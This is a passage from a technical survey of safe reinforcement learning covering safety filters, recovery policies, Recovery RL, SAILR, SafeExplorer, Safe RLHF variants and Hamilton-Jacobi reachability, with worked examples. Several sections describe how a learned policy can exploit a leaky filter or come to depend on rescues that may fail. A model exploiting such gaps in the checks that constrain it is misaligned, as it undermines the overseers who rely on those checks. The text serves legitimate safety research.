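The switch compares risk with ε and ignores how much reward is at stake. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a safe action gives a reward of 6. Action C gives 6.01 with a violation probability of 0.099, and action D gives 1,000 with a violation probability of 0.101. The switch allows C and blocks D. Since the task policy trains on reward alone, it learns to prefer C to the safe action, and the robot takes an almost 10% chance of a violation for an extra 0.01 of reward. With a penalty of 40 per violation instead, C scores 2.05 and D scores about 996, so the agent would prefer the safe action to C, but would still take D. No value of ε produces both choices, because any threshold that allows D also allows C.

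A threshold on each action can also block risks that the designer's overall limit would permit. Suppose the milk carton is full in half of attempts and nearly empty in the rest. Pulling fast adds 1 unit of reward at a 0.04 risk of a spill when the carton is full, and 20 units at a 0.06 risk when it is nearly empty. With ε at 0.05, the robot pulls fast only when the carton is full, so its average gain is 0.5 and its average risk is 0.02. If the designer requires only that no more than 5% of attempts end in a spill, the robot could pull fast every time, with an average gain of 10.5 and an average risk of exactly 0.05.

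Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their task policy converges to the best behaviour that satisfies a risk limit at every step. A policy that only has to satisfy the limit over the whole attempt may get more reward.

### A filter that costs no reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that overrides a policy's actions need not lower the reward the policy can eventually earn, if the filter meets strict conditions. Earlier work in control engineering gave reasons to expect a loss. A task policy that does not take the filter into account may keep proposing unsafe actions, making the system oscillate as the filter repeatedly overrides them.

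In some tasks, the agent must avoid failure states with probability 1. It can be in a state that is not itself a failure but from which it can no longer avoid one, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The *maximal safe set* is the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the agent forever, regardless of chance. An action is safe if every possible next state is in this set.

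A filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action φ(s, a) that the agent executes. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions everywhere in the maximal safe set:

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

To be minimally restrictive, the filter must meet the second condition. It may intervene only if an action could take the agent to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. It may not reject an action merely because the action looks risky or because the available recovery policy could not handle the consequences.

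The task policy trains with this filter treated as part of the environment. The theorem also assumes that every attempt starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. The theorem then gives three results. First, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whichever algorithm trains it. Second, an algorithm proven to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter, as long as its usual conditions hold, such as enough exploration. Third, the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never causes a violation.

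The last part follows from comparing two equations for the best achievable value V(s) of a state. With the filter, the agent can propose any action:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). Without the filter, the agent may choose only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }.

Suppose a gentle pull is worth 5 and easing the carton back is worth 2, and both are safe. A sharp pull is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with easing back. The three proposals are then worth 5, 2 and 2 in the filtered environment, and the two safe actions are worth 5 and 2, so the maximum is 5 in both cases. The filter's first condition ensures that it adds no unsafe option, and the second that it removes no safe one, so the two equations are the same in every state. Because γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution,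 so the best achievable values are also the same.

In this example, the result is the same whether the task policy proposes a sharp pull or easing back. If easing back were the best safe action, a perfectly trained task policy could still propose a sharp pull every time. The task policy may therefore be dangerous without the filter, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never cause a violation. In the earlier example, a perfect filter blocks action A, so the agent earns 6 instead of 10. This loss comes from the requirement of absolute safety and would be the same for any method that meets it.

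### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe reinforcement-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it must drive fast along a circle inside a square of walls. They trained the task policy with soft actor-critic in both tasks, and a learned fallback policy took over when the filter rejected an action.

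They built two filters. The value-based filter compares a learned estimate of safety with a threshold, much like Recovery RL's switch. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car cannot hit a fixed wall. They compared the filters with soft actor-critic without a filter and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established single-policy method. They ran each method five times from different random starting conditions.

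With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task. With the value-based filter, it had some, but fewer than with either comparison method. In the Goal task, both filtered policies reached nearly the same return, and CPO needed much longer training to match them. In the Circle task, the agent learned faster and reached a higher final return with the rollout-based filter than with any alternative. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward in this task encourages high speed near the walls, so the filter keeps the agent from wasting training time on crashes.

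The zero applies only to the task policy's training. The fallback policy and its safety estimate had already trained for 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 steps of practice in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion accurately at every step, which a robot handling milk cartons may not have.

### Where learned filters fall short

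The theorem does not fully cover either filter in these tests. The rollout-based filter prevents violations, but it rejects any action after which its fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better policy could. The value-based filter has errors in its safety estimate. Its good returns therefore do not follow from the proof, but they are evidence that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough in two fairly simple tasks.

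An over-cautious filter violates the second condition. If it also replaces the gentle pull with easing back, all three proposals in the carton example are worth 2, and the agent loses 3 units however long it trains. A leaky filter violates the first. If it lets the sharp pull through, the agent can enter a state from which nobody can guarantee safety. Training on reward makes this worse, because the task policy learns to repeat any rewarding action that the filter wrongly allows. A learned filter can be over-cautious in some states and leaky in others, so changing its threshold may reduce one fault and increase the other. Oh and colleagues tested a range of thresholds for their value-based filter and chose 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle.

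Recovery RL is further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Its critic is learned, its threshold permits some risk by design, and its switching rule changes as the critic and the recovery policy learn. The task policy therefore trains in a changing environment, while the convergence result assumes a fixed one. If chance events can cause an accident from every state, the maximal safe set is empty and no perfect filter exists.

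### Violations that the robot can afford

The argument for a separate recovery policy is strongest when a single violation does serious damage, and weaker when each violation does little harm and a limited number are acceptable. Suppose the gripper's rubber pads wear a little whenever they scrape the shelf, and the owner accepts 25 scrapes per shift. The robot should use those scrapes where they save the most time. A switch that blocks every likely scrape would leave the allowance unused, while one that allows them all could use it up on scrapes that save little time.

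A single-policy method with a multiplier suits this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violation. When the penalty is set correctly, the robot accepts a scrape only if the reward it gains outweighs the penalty. Spoor and colleagues plot the highest return their policies achieved at each level of cost, and the slope of this curve shows how much extra return a slightly larger cost budget would allow. They found that the slope varied between tasks and along the same curve, so a small change in the budget can affect return a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task and the current budget.

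If the designer can express the harm of a violation in units of reward, a fixed penalty can be the right objective. Suppose cleaning up after a violation from action A is equivalent to losing 30 units of reward. A is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 on average, more than the 6 from B, and a threshold of 0.05 would block A even though it is the better choice.

A single policy also makes more sense when violations during training are tolerable. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) trained one policy to follow demand while keeping temperatures within limits, and learned multipliers led to fewer violations than fixed ones. Early in training, the policy followed demand closely but broke the limits, which it later learned to respect. If early violations do no harm, as in a simulator, there is less reason to collect accident data and train a recovery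 policy. But the designer also has to tolerate exceeding the constraint limit somewhat, as the PID version did in Spoor and colleagues' test. Thananjeyan and colleagues left settings with less serious violations to future work.

### Separate models with one policy

A method can measure reward and safety separately and still train only one policy. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) does this with language models. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, and its response is the action.

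People may want a response to be helpful and harmless, and the two can conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, explain, Safe RLHF trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then trains the language model to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

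where x is the prompt, y is the response, r and c are the outputs of the reward and cost models, and τ is the limit on average harm. The KL term measures how far the language model has moved from its starting version, and β controls how strongly the objective discourages this.

The update combines the two scores again. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an implementation for this kind of problem that subtracts a multiplier times the cost from each response's reward, then trains the language model on the result. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) counts three trained models in Safe RLHF: the reward model, the cost model and one language model that has to satisfy both. The reward and cost gradients can therefore still conflict, and the multiplier still has to be chosen. Many of the single-policy methods that Thananjeyan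 and colleagues compared with Recovery RL also pair a separate safety critic with just one policy.

Later versions of Safe RLHF change the constraint or the penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch of responses exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues object to constraining the average because it can hide rare but severe harm. Their method, RAD, ranks the responses of the new model and of a reference model by cost and compares the two at each rank. It adds up the gaps where the new model is less harmful and requires the total to reach a set value. Ranks where the new model is more harmful count as zero, so the constraint alone does not prevent the worst few responses from getting worse, although the designer can give those ranks more weight. In their tests, RAD produced less harmful responses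 than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful. It still uses a multiplier to train one language model to be both helpful and harmless.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the language model, but it still weighs reward and cost together while the model generates its response. A counterpart to Recovery RL would instead train one language model only to be helpful and have a second write the response whenever the cost model rated the first one's draft above a threshold.

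## How should the task policy learn from steps it did not take?

During an intervention, the task policy proposes one action, but the robot executes a different one chosen by the recovery policy. Recovery RL credits the resulting reward and next state to the proposed action. Other methods assign the proposed action a value of zero, penalize the intervention, or leave the step out of the update. This choice affects whether the task policy learns to avoid danger or to rely on the recovery policy.

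### Credit for the proposal

If the task buffer stored executed actions, then each time the recovery policy replaced a sharp pull, the buffer would record only easing the carton back. Soft actor-critic could use that record to improve its estimate of Q(s, easing back), but it would have no data on sharp pulls in that state, because the switch stops them all. Its estimate of Q(s, sharp pull) would then depend on the network's starting weights and on what it has learned about similar actions. If that estimate is high, the task policy would keep proposing sharp pulls, and each proposal would add another record of easing back.

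Action relabelling breaks this loop because it stores the sharp pull together with the outcome. Thananjeyan and colleagues justify it by describing a second environment, in which the recovery policy is part of the way the world responds. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. In the second environment, the probability is

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if (s, a) is in the safe set,

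P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a_rec) if (s, a) is in the recovery set.

In this environment, a sharp pull returns the carton to the shelf, so the relabelled record describes the environment correctly. An off-policy algorithm that learns Q can use the record unchanged, because it only needs to know what followed action a in state s, whichever policy chose a. *SafeExplorer* criticises relabelling in on-policy learning but accepts that it is coherent here.

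Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL without relabelling in Object Extraction, and the agent rarely completed the task. The effect was large, but they report it for only this task. The red block stands among other blocks, so the switch may reject many of the movements that bring the gripper close to it. In a task with few interventions, relabelling would change few records and might matter less.

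The second environment also changes during training, because P′ depends on the critic and the recovery policy, and the algorithm can update both after every step. The same proposal can therefore have different results within one attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of learning in a changing environment is unfinished. If P′ stayed fixed after pretraining, the usual results for the task policy's algorithm would apply. Any improvement to the task policy in the second environment would then also improve the composite policy in the real one, because the rewards are the same.

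Relabelled records can go out of date for the same reason. The record "easing back put the carton on the shelf" stays true as long as the carton behaves the same way, but "a sharp pull put the carton on the shelf" is true only while the switch blocks sharp pulls and the recovery policy responds to them in the same way. Old records can stay in the buffers for a long time, since these hold up to 100,000 transitions in the manipulation tasks and a million in the others. If the critic overestimates the risk of gentle pulls early on and the switch blocks them, the task policy may keep learning from those records that gentle pulls are useless long after the switch has begun to allow them. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining would prevent this.

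### A policy that counts on rescue

Suppose a jar stands between the gripper and the carton. The robot can take a safe detour round the jar, which has a value of 5. It can also take a shortcut by reaching straight past the jar, but this would probably knock the jar over, so the switch rejects the shortcut and the recovery policy lifts the arm clear. The lift happens to leave the gripper close to the carton, in a state with a value of 8. With γ = 0.99 and no reward on the step itself, relabelling moves the value of the shortcut towards 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. This is higher than the detour's value, so the task policy learns to attempt the shortcut and let the recovery policy lift the arm.

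This is the right choice in terms of reward, because the composite policy does collect 7.92. As with a perfect filter, the task policy gains no extra reward by proposing the safe action itself, since the arm rises either way. Soft actor-critic may even favour the dangerous proposals, because it rewards varied actions and many different reaches towards the jar trigger the lift, whereas only one action proposes it directly.

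This reliance becomes a problem when rescues can fail. Suppose the lift knocks over the jar with probability p, which ends the attempt with no further reward. The shortcut is then worth (1 − p) × 7.92, which is above 5 when p is below about 0.37. The task policy's training counts the lost reward but not the broken jar. The switch does not test the recovery policy's action, so it can only help by keeping the robot away from the jar. With the settings of Navigation 1, it leaves the task policy in control unless the probability of a violation two steps ahead exceeds 0.47. The robot could therefore learn to depend on a rescue that fails a third of the time.

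### A value of zero for rejected actions

Goodall and Belardinelli argue that relabelling does not solve the underlying problem. Early in training, the switch may wrongly allow some unsafe actions, and the task policy can get stuck proposing them if they earn a high reward. Suppose the robot got past the jar a few times before the critic had learned that the shortcut was dangerous, and the shortcut's estimated value rose to 9. Once the switch rejects the shortcut, relabelled records lower the estimate to 7.92, which is still above the detour's value.

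Their remedy is a *safety-aware Bellman operator*, a rule for updating the task policy's values:

new Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] if a is acceptable in s, and 0 otherwise.

The maximum is over the next action a′. An action is acceptable if the chance of a violation stays below the limit when the recovery policy takes over after it. At an intervention, the algorithm moves the value of the rejected proposal towards 0 and updates the value of the executed action using its actual outcome. In the example, the shortcut's value falls to 0 and the lift's value rises to 7.92, provided that the lift is acceptable. This favours proposing the lift, so the task policy can reach the better state without an intervention.

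Goodall and Belardinelli prove that applying this rule repeatedly converges if γ is below 1 and every reward lies between 0 and some maximum. If the largest difference between any two tables of values is D, then after one update the entries for rejected actions are 0 in both tables, and the other entries differ by at most γD. With γ = 0.99, the largest difference at least halves every 69 updates, so all starting tables converge to the same final table.

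This part of the argument works for negative rewards too. The rewards must be non-negative only so that the final table describes the best policy among the acceptable actions. If no reward is negative, no return can be below 0, so a rejected action, which has a value of 0, can never look better than an acceptable one. In Object Extraction, however, the reward is −1 on every step until the gripper lifts the block. If the lift is 30 steps away, even the best sequence of actions has a return of about −26. A rejected action would look much better, and the task policy would learn to propose the actions that the switch rejects. The error would also spread to earlier states, because the state would seem to be worth 0 and the task policy would learn to head for it.

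Adding 1 to every reward does not fix this. Every step before the lift would then earn 0, and because the attempt ends with the lift, success and failure would have the same return. A designer could instead give rejected actions the lowest possible return, which is −100 for a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99.

Assigning rejected actions a value of 0 can also discourage them too little or too much. If the only reward is 1 for taking out the carton, every action has a value of 0 until the agent first succeeds, so rejected actions look no worse than the others. But if the critic wrongly rejects a gentle pull, the pull's value of 0 discourages the task policy from proposing it again, and it may go untried long after the critic has improved enough to allow it.

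### Charging for interventions

SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), records an intervention as the end of the attempt. A backup policy guides the agent to safety, but the task policy's record shows a move into a dead end with a reward of −1 and nothing afterwards. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this is worse than any return the agent can earn without an intervention, and it discourages unsafe proposals even before the agent has earned any reward. In the example, the shortcut is worth −1 and the detour 5. The lift gets no credit in the record, so the task policy can learn its value only by proposing it.

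Avoiding needless interventions matters more when the task policy is penalised for them. SAILR intervenes only when the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds the risk of letting the backup policy act by more than a threshold. If every available action has a risk of about 0.4, a fixed limit of 0.3 would reject and penalise all of them, whereas SAILR would penalise only those clearly riskier than the backup policy's choice.

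A milder method subtracts a penalty at each recovery step and lets the attempt continue. *SafeExplorer* describes such a method for legged robots. In the jar example, with one recovery step, a penalty of 1 reduces the value of the shortcut from 7.92 to 6.92, still above the detour's 5. The penalty has to exceed 2.92 before the task policy learns to take the detour, and like any fixed penalty, it has to grow with the scale of the rewards. SAILR largely avoids this problem because the task policy loses all later reward after an intervention, however large that reward is.

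### On-policy updates

SAILR and *SafeExplorer* both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy algorithm. It makes actions more likely if high returns follow them. In the basic form of such methods, the gradient is the average of

(sum over steps of ∇log π(a_t | s_t)) × return,

where ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction of change in the policy's weights that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t.

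Suppose the task policy draws the strength of a pull from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where negative values mean pushing back. The gradient term for the mean is the sampled strength times the return. Positive and negative samples are equally likely, so their effects cancel on average unless the strength influences the return. Now suppose the recovery policy always acts with strength −2, and the algorithm records this as the task policy's own action. Each rescue with a return of 8 then lowers the mean by an amount proportional to 16. No positive samples offset this, even if pushing back was no better than any other action. PPO subtracts an estimate of the state's value from the return, which reduces the error but removes it in this example only if the estimate is exact.

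The standard correction for data from another policy is *importance sampling*. It multiplies the step's contribution by the ratio

π_task(a | s) / π_rec(a | s),

which compares how likely each policy was to choose the executed action. For continuous actions, both likelihoods are probability densities. If the recovery policy is slightly random, with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.1, its density at −2 is about 4, while the task policy's density there is 0.054. The ratio is about 0.014. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the ratio is about 0.00014. A deterministic recovery policy puts all its probability on a single value and has no density, so the ratio is undefined. Many recovery policies are deterministic, including planners that always choose the best plan they find. Some methods cap very large ratios, but a cap is no help when there is no ratio to begin with.

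Importance sampling also works poorly with random recovery policies. They are designed to act differently from the task policy, so most importance ratios are tiny and a few are enormous. *SafeExplorer* measured gradient variance up to 13 orders of magnitude higher with importance sampling than with its own method.

That method is a *masked policy gradient*, which leaves the recovery policy's steps out of the first factor:

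gradient = average of (sum over the task policy's steps of ∇log π(a_t | s_t)) × return.

The proof starts by writing the probability of a whole attempt as a product of four parts: the probabilities of the starting state, the task policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the task policy's part depends on the weights being trained, so the others drop out of the logarithm's derivative, and the recovery policy's density is never needed. The return still includes rewards from during and after the rescue. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the composite policy's expected return, although PPO's usual approximations add some error in practice.

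The theorem applies only if the state alone determines which policy acts. In *SafeExplorer*, the recovery policy takes over when the robot's height and tilt are too far from its normal upright posture, regardless of what the task policy would have done. In Recovery RL, the switch depends on the action the task policy proposes. If the task policy proposes a sharp pull 30% of the time, the recovery policy acts 30% of the time, and training can change that percentage. A mask would delete the steps on which the task policy proposed a sharp pull, along with the information about what such a proposal leads to.

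*SafeExplorer* also names relabelling as a source of bias in on-policy algorithms. The example above shows the bias from storing the recovery policy's action, but the case against storing the task policy's proposed action is weaker. If the state alone triggers the switch to the recovery policy, the proposal does not affect what happens next. All proposals are then followed by the same average return, so their effects on the basic gradient cancel on average, adding noise but no bias. The cancellation is less exact in PPO, because it reuses each batch for several rounds of updates and limits the size of each change. If the proposal triggers the switch, the relabelled record is a fair sample from the second environment P′, as long as P′ stays fixed during the update.

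### What the mask leaves out

The masked gradient does not discourage reliance on rescue. It trains the task policy for the composite policy's return, so an action that leads out of the safe region still gets credit for whatever the robot earns after a successful rescue. *SafeExplorer* reduces this credit by counting the task reward during a rescue as zero. If the environment and the recovery policy are both deterministic, the value of a state at the start of a rescue is then

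γᵏ × (value of the state where the task policy resumes) after a successful rescue of k steps,

γᵏ⁻¹ × (reward on the last step) if the rescue fails at step k.

The algorithm stores these values in place of the critic's own estimates. In the jar example, the state worth 8 would count as 6.5 after a 20-step rescue, which is still more than the detour is worth. A rescue of 47 steps or more would be worth less than the detour. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average rescue took 159 steps, which would reduce 8 to 1.6.

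The mask also removes every step on which the task policy could have learned how to recover. *SafeExplorer* therefore adds an imitation term to the training loss:

−(λ/N) × sum over recovery steps of w_t · log π_task(a_rec | s_t).

N is the number of recovery steps in the batch, and λ, normally 0.001, controls the strength of the imitation. The weight w_t is 1 if the rescue that includes step t brought the robot back to the safe region, and 0 if it ended in a fall. For example, if a batch contains three rescues of ten steps each and one ends in a fall, the task policy learns to imitate the recovery policy on 20 of the 30 steps.

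Without this *outcome gate*, the imitation term would train the task policy to copy all of the recovery policy's actions, including those that preceded falls. The gate mattered most on Ant, where the recovery policy often failed. The gate is crude because it discards good early actions if the rescue later fails and keeps poor ones if the robot recovers anyway. A finer version weighted actions by how much the estimated value changed during the rescue, but it was unstable on two of the three simulated robots. The imitation term also, by design, adds some bias to the masked gradient.

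*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes auxiliary rewards for a similar purpose. They are meant to reduce an "adversarial phenomenon" that can degrade performance while the agent learns the task, and in the paper's experiments they helped the task policy learn recovery actions. The bouncing in the early Maze attempts shows how two policies can work against each other.

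### Is the task policy safe alone?

A designer may want to remove the recovery policy after training. Wagener and colleagues mention safety mechanisms that depend on resources available only during training, such as heavy computation for planning. How the task policy learns from steps it did not take also matters if the recovery policy stays, because a task policy that often triggers the recovery policy gives it more chances to fail.

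*SafeExplorer* gives a bound on how much the return can change without the recovery policy. Write J for the return of the task policy alone, J_mix for the return of the composite policy, and r_max for the largest reward or penalty on any step. Let β be the share of time that the task policy alone would spend outside the safe region, with early steps counting more because of the discount. Then

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 · r_max · β / (1 − γ)².

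The two policies behave identically inside the safe region, so only states outside it contribute to the difference. In those states, taking one action from the task policy instead of the recovery policy changes the later return by at most 2 · r_max/(1 − γ). The bound multiplies this by β, and by 1/(1 − γ) to sum over the steps of an attempt.

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 · β · r_max. But any return lies between −100 · r_max and 100 · r_max, so two returns cannot differ by more than 200 · r_max, and the bound is informative only if β is below 0.01. At β = 0.001, the returns can differ by at most 20 · r_max, a tenth of the full range. At β = 0.02, the bound is 400 · r_max, which any two policies satisfy.

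Keeping β below 0.01 is hard. Suppose the task policy leaves the safe region with a probability of 0.001 on each step, and the recovery policy brings it back in about five steps. During training, the robot then spends about 0.5% of its time outside the region. If the task policy could never get back by itself, β would be about 0.09. The share of recovery steps is easy to count during training, but it can greatly overstate how well the task policy would manage without the recovery policy. To guarantee a β below 0.01 without assuming that the task policy can get back by itself, the chance of leaving would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per step. *SafeExplorer* therefore uses the bound mainly to show that less time outside the region allows a smaller gap. The bound applies only to return, not to the number of falls.

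SAILR comes with a guarantee about safety without interventions. Let e be the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best possible return in the environment with penalties. Wagener and colleagues prove that, with a suitable intervention rule, the discounted chance of a violation under the task policy alone is at most the backup policy's chance plus e. The return is lower than that of any chosen comparison policy by at most

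2/(1 − γ) × (probability that the rule would override the comparison policy) + e.

With γ = 0.99, a comparison policy that the rule would override in 1% of attempts has an advantage of at most 2 + e, where the highest possible return is 100. The safety guarantee is more demanding, because a shortfall of e = 0.5, only 0.5% of the highest possible return, allows the chance of a violation to rise by 50 percentage points. The guarantee is therefore useful only if training comes extremely close to the best policy, and in a complex task nobody knows the best return.

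The more direct check is to switch off the recovery policy and count the falls. *SafeExplorer* did this with its final policies. On Ant, its task policy alone fell 90 times on average during the evaluation, compared with 939 times for a policy trained with PPO and no recovery policy. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the returns with and without recovery came to differ by no more than the variation between training runs. On Go1, a simulated robot dog, the task policy earned less without recovery, and the recovery policy was still acting on about 5% of steps at the end of training. For this reason, *SafeExplorer* treats the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system.

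## From which states can recovery still succeed?

A recovery policy can prevent an accident only if it takes over while the accident is still avoidable. The latest safe moment to take over depends on the system's dynamics, so it is easiest to find when the designer knows them. Suppose the designer knows how each action changes the state, apart from disturbances of limited size, such as gusts of wind.

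### Safe now and already lost

A car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 m/s every second, so it needs 10 m to stop. Nine metres from the wall, the car has violated no constraint, but it will hit the wall unless it can steer round it. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) attributes such cases to bounded actuation. Motors and brakes have limited force, so a robot can satisfy every constraint now and still lack the force to satisfy them later.

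Recovery can become impossible well before the violation. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and brakes fully from 9.9 m, it hits the wall at 1 m/s after 1.8 seconds. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, it spends 18 steps in states that look safe but from which it cannot avoid the wall. Whether the car can stop depends on its speed as well as its distance. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop, so 30 m is too short, while at 10 m/s it can still stop from 12 m.

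The recoverable states form the maximal safe set from Oh and colleagues' theorem, the largest set in which some control can keep the system free of violations for ever. A set R has this property if it contains no violating state and

for every s in R, there is an action a such that every possible next state is in R.

"Every possible" refers to the disturbances. If two sets have the property, so does their union, because the action that worked for a state in its original set still works in the union. The union of all sets with the property is therefore the largest one.

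When the number of states is finite, a computer can find this set by starting with all non-violating states and repeatedly deleting those from which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until there are none left to delete. Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares and can change its speed by at most one square per step before each move. At speed 2 with no free square ahead, even braking to speed 1 causes a crash, so the first round deletes that state. At speed 3 with two free squares, the car can brake to speed 2 and survive the move, but it ends up in the state just deleted, so the second round deletes its starting state too. The third round deletes speed 4 with five free squares. In the states that remain, the car has at least three free squares at speed 3 and at least six at speed 4.

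A particular recovery policy may be able to rescue the system from only some of the recoverable states. If the real car could swerve past the end of the wall from 9 m, that state would be recoverable, but not by a policy that only brakes. Goodall and Belardinelli make the same distinction for probabilities. The states in which a given policy keeps the risk below a limit are a subset of those in which the best policy does. The switch has to use the smaller set because the available recovery policy has to perform the rescue.

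### The last moment to brake

A car braking from speed v at constant deceleration b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) meters. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², it takes 2 seconds and 10 meters to stop.

Braking at 10 m would be soon enough if the controller could react at any instant. But suppose it chooses an action only every 0.1 seconds and the car is 10.5 m from the wall. The car can still stop, so a switch that tests only the present state leaves the task policy in control. If the task policy holds the speed, the car is 9.5 m from the wall one step later and can no longer stop. The switch therefore has to test the state that follows the proposed action. For an action that holds the speed for a time Δt at distance d, the condition is

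d − v · Δt ≥ v²/(2b).

The step takes 1 m and the stop takes 10 m, so recovery must start as soon as the distance falls below 11 m.

The distance required depends on the task policy's action. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car covers 1.015 m during the step and reaches 10.3 m/s, then needs another 10.6 m to stop. The switch should allow this action only if at least 11.6 m remain. With 11.3 m remaining, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate at 3 m/s².

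All these distances depend on the deceleration in the model. If the road is wet and the true deceleration is 4 m/s², stopping takes 12.5 m. A car that starts to brake 10 m from the wall hits it at √(10² − 2 × 4 × 10), or about 4.5 m/s. The recovery policy brakes as hard as it can, but it starts too late because the model overestimates the deceleration. The designer could assume 4 m/s² from the beginning and start recovery at 13.5 m. On a dry road, the task policy would lose 2.5 m that it could have used safely.

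Recovery RL has no such formula for its boundary. Thananjeyan describes the method as switching to recovery at the edge of a learned safe set.

### Four conditions for a safe recovery policy

A recovery policy can keep the system safe for ever if four conditions hold:

- The system starts in a state from which the recovery policy can rescue it.
- The switch admits a task action only if the recovery policy can rescue the system from every state that may follow.
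- Every rescue ends in a region where the recovery policy can keep the system safe indefinitely.
- The model covers all the disturbances that actually occur.

The region where a prediction ends matters because the prediction covers only a limited time. Suppose a drone's recovery policy can dodge every obstacle for the next ten seconds, but will then be flying the drone at full speed towards a cliff. A ten-second simulation shows no collision, although the drone may already be unable to avoid a crash. Stopping is a safe ending for a car in front of a fixed wall, but not on a railway crossing.

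Cinun and Hu's safety test for a four-legged robot requires the backup manoeuvre, which slows the robot to rest, to avoid collisions throughout the prediction and end in a region the robot never leaves under the backup controller. The robot measures distances along 120 laser rays, and the test checks each ray at 20 future times, for a total of 2,400 clearances. If a command fails the test, the method changes it by the smallest amount that lets it pass, instead of handing control to the backup manoeuvre. The guarantee applies to a simplified continuous-time model of the robot, and it covers the predicted manoeuvre only at the 20 times checked.

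One can prove by induction that the four conditions are sufficient. Let T be the region where rescues end, which contains no violating state and which the recovery policy never leaves. Let R be the set of states from which the recovery policy reaches T within N steps without a violation, under any disturbances the model allows. R includes T and contains no violating state.

At step 0 the system is in R, by the condition on the start. Now suppose that it is in R at step t. There are three possibilities for the next step:

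- The switch admits the task policy's action. It does so only if every possible next state is in R.
- The recovery policy acts and the system is already in T. The system stays in T, which is part of R.
- The recovery policy acts and the system is outside T. The rescue takes at most N steps from here, so after one step it takes at most N − 1 more. The next state is therefore in R as well.

In each case the system is in R at step t + 1, so by induction it is in R at every step and never violates a constraint.

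The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, which could be untrained or even designed to cause a crash. Designers therefore have to verify only the recovery policy, which can be much simpler than a neural network. A set smaller than the largest possible R is just as safe, but it restricts the task policy to fewer states and may reduce reward.

The proof fails if any one of the conditions is missing. A car that starts 9 m from the wall starts outside R. A switch that tests only the present state can let the car leave R at 10.5 m. On the wet road, the model's R includes some states from which the car cannot stop.

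### A trusted controller with a known region

The *Simplex architecture*, an older switching method from control engineering, pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs the system until the state nears the edge of the region that the simple controller can handle, and then the simple one takes over. Goodall and Belardinelli name this architecture as one of the ideas behind later safety filters.

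To build such a system, engineers need a model of the machine, the simple controller, and a proof that this controller keeps the machine safe throughout a particular region. They don't need to prove anything about the complex controller, which may contain errors. But if the simple controller can handle only a small region, the complex one can operate only within that region.

### Computing the largest set

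Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a model to calculate the largest recoverable set. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) use it to protect a robot during learning. They treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid a violation and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within given bounds.

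The calculation needs a safety margin that is negative in violating states, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have, starting from state x, if both players make their best moves. For the car,

V = d − v²/(2b),

where b is now the weakest deceleration that the bounds allow. At 12 m and 10 m/s, V is 2 m if the brakes always achieve 5 m/s², and −0.5 m if they may achieve only 4. The recoverable states are those where V is at least 0. Fisac and colleagues' switch lets the task policy take any action while V is above 0. Otherwise it applies the action that increases V most under the worst disturbance.

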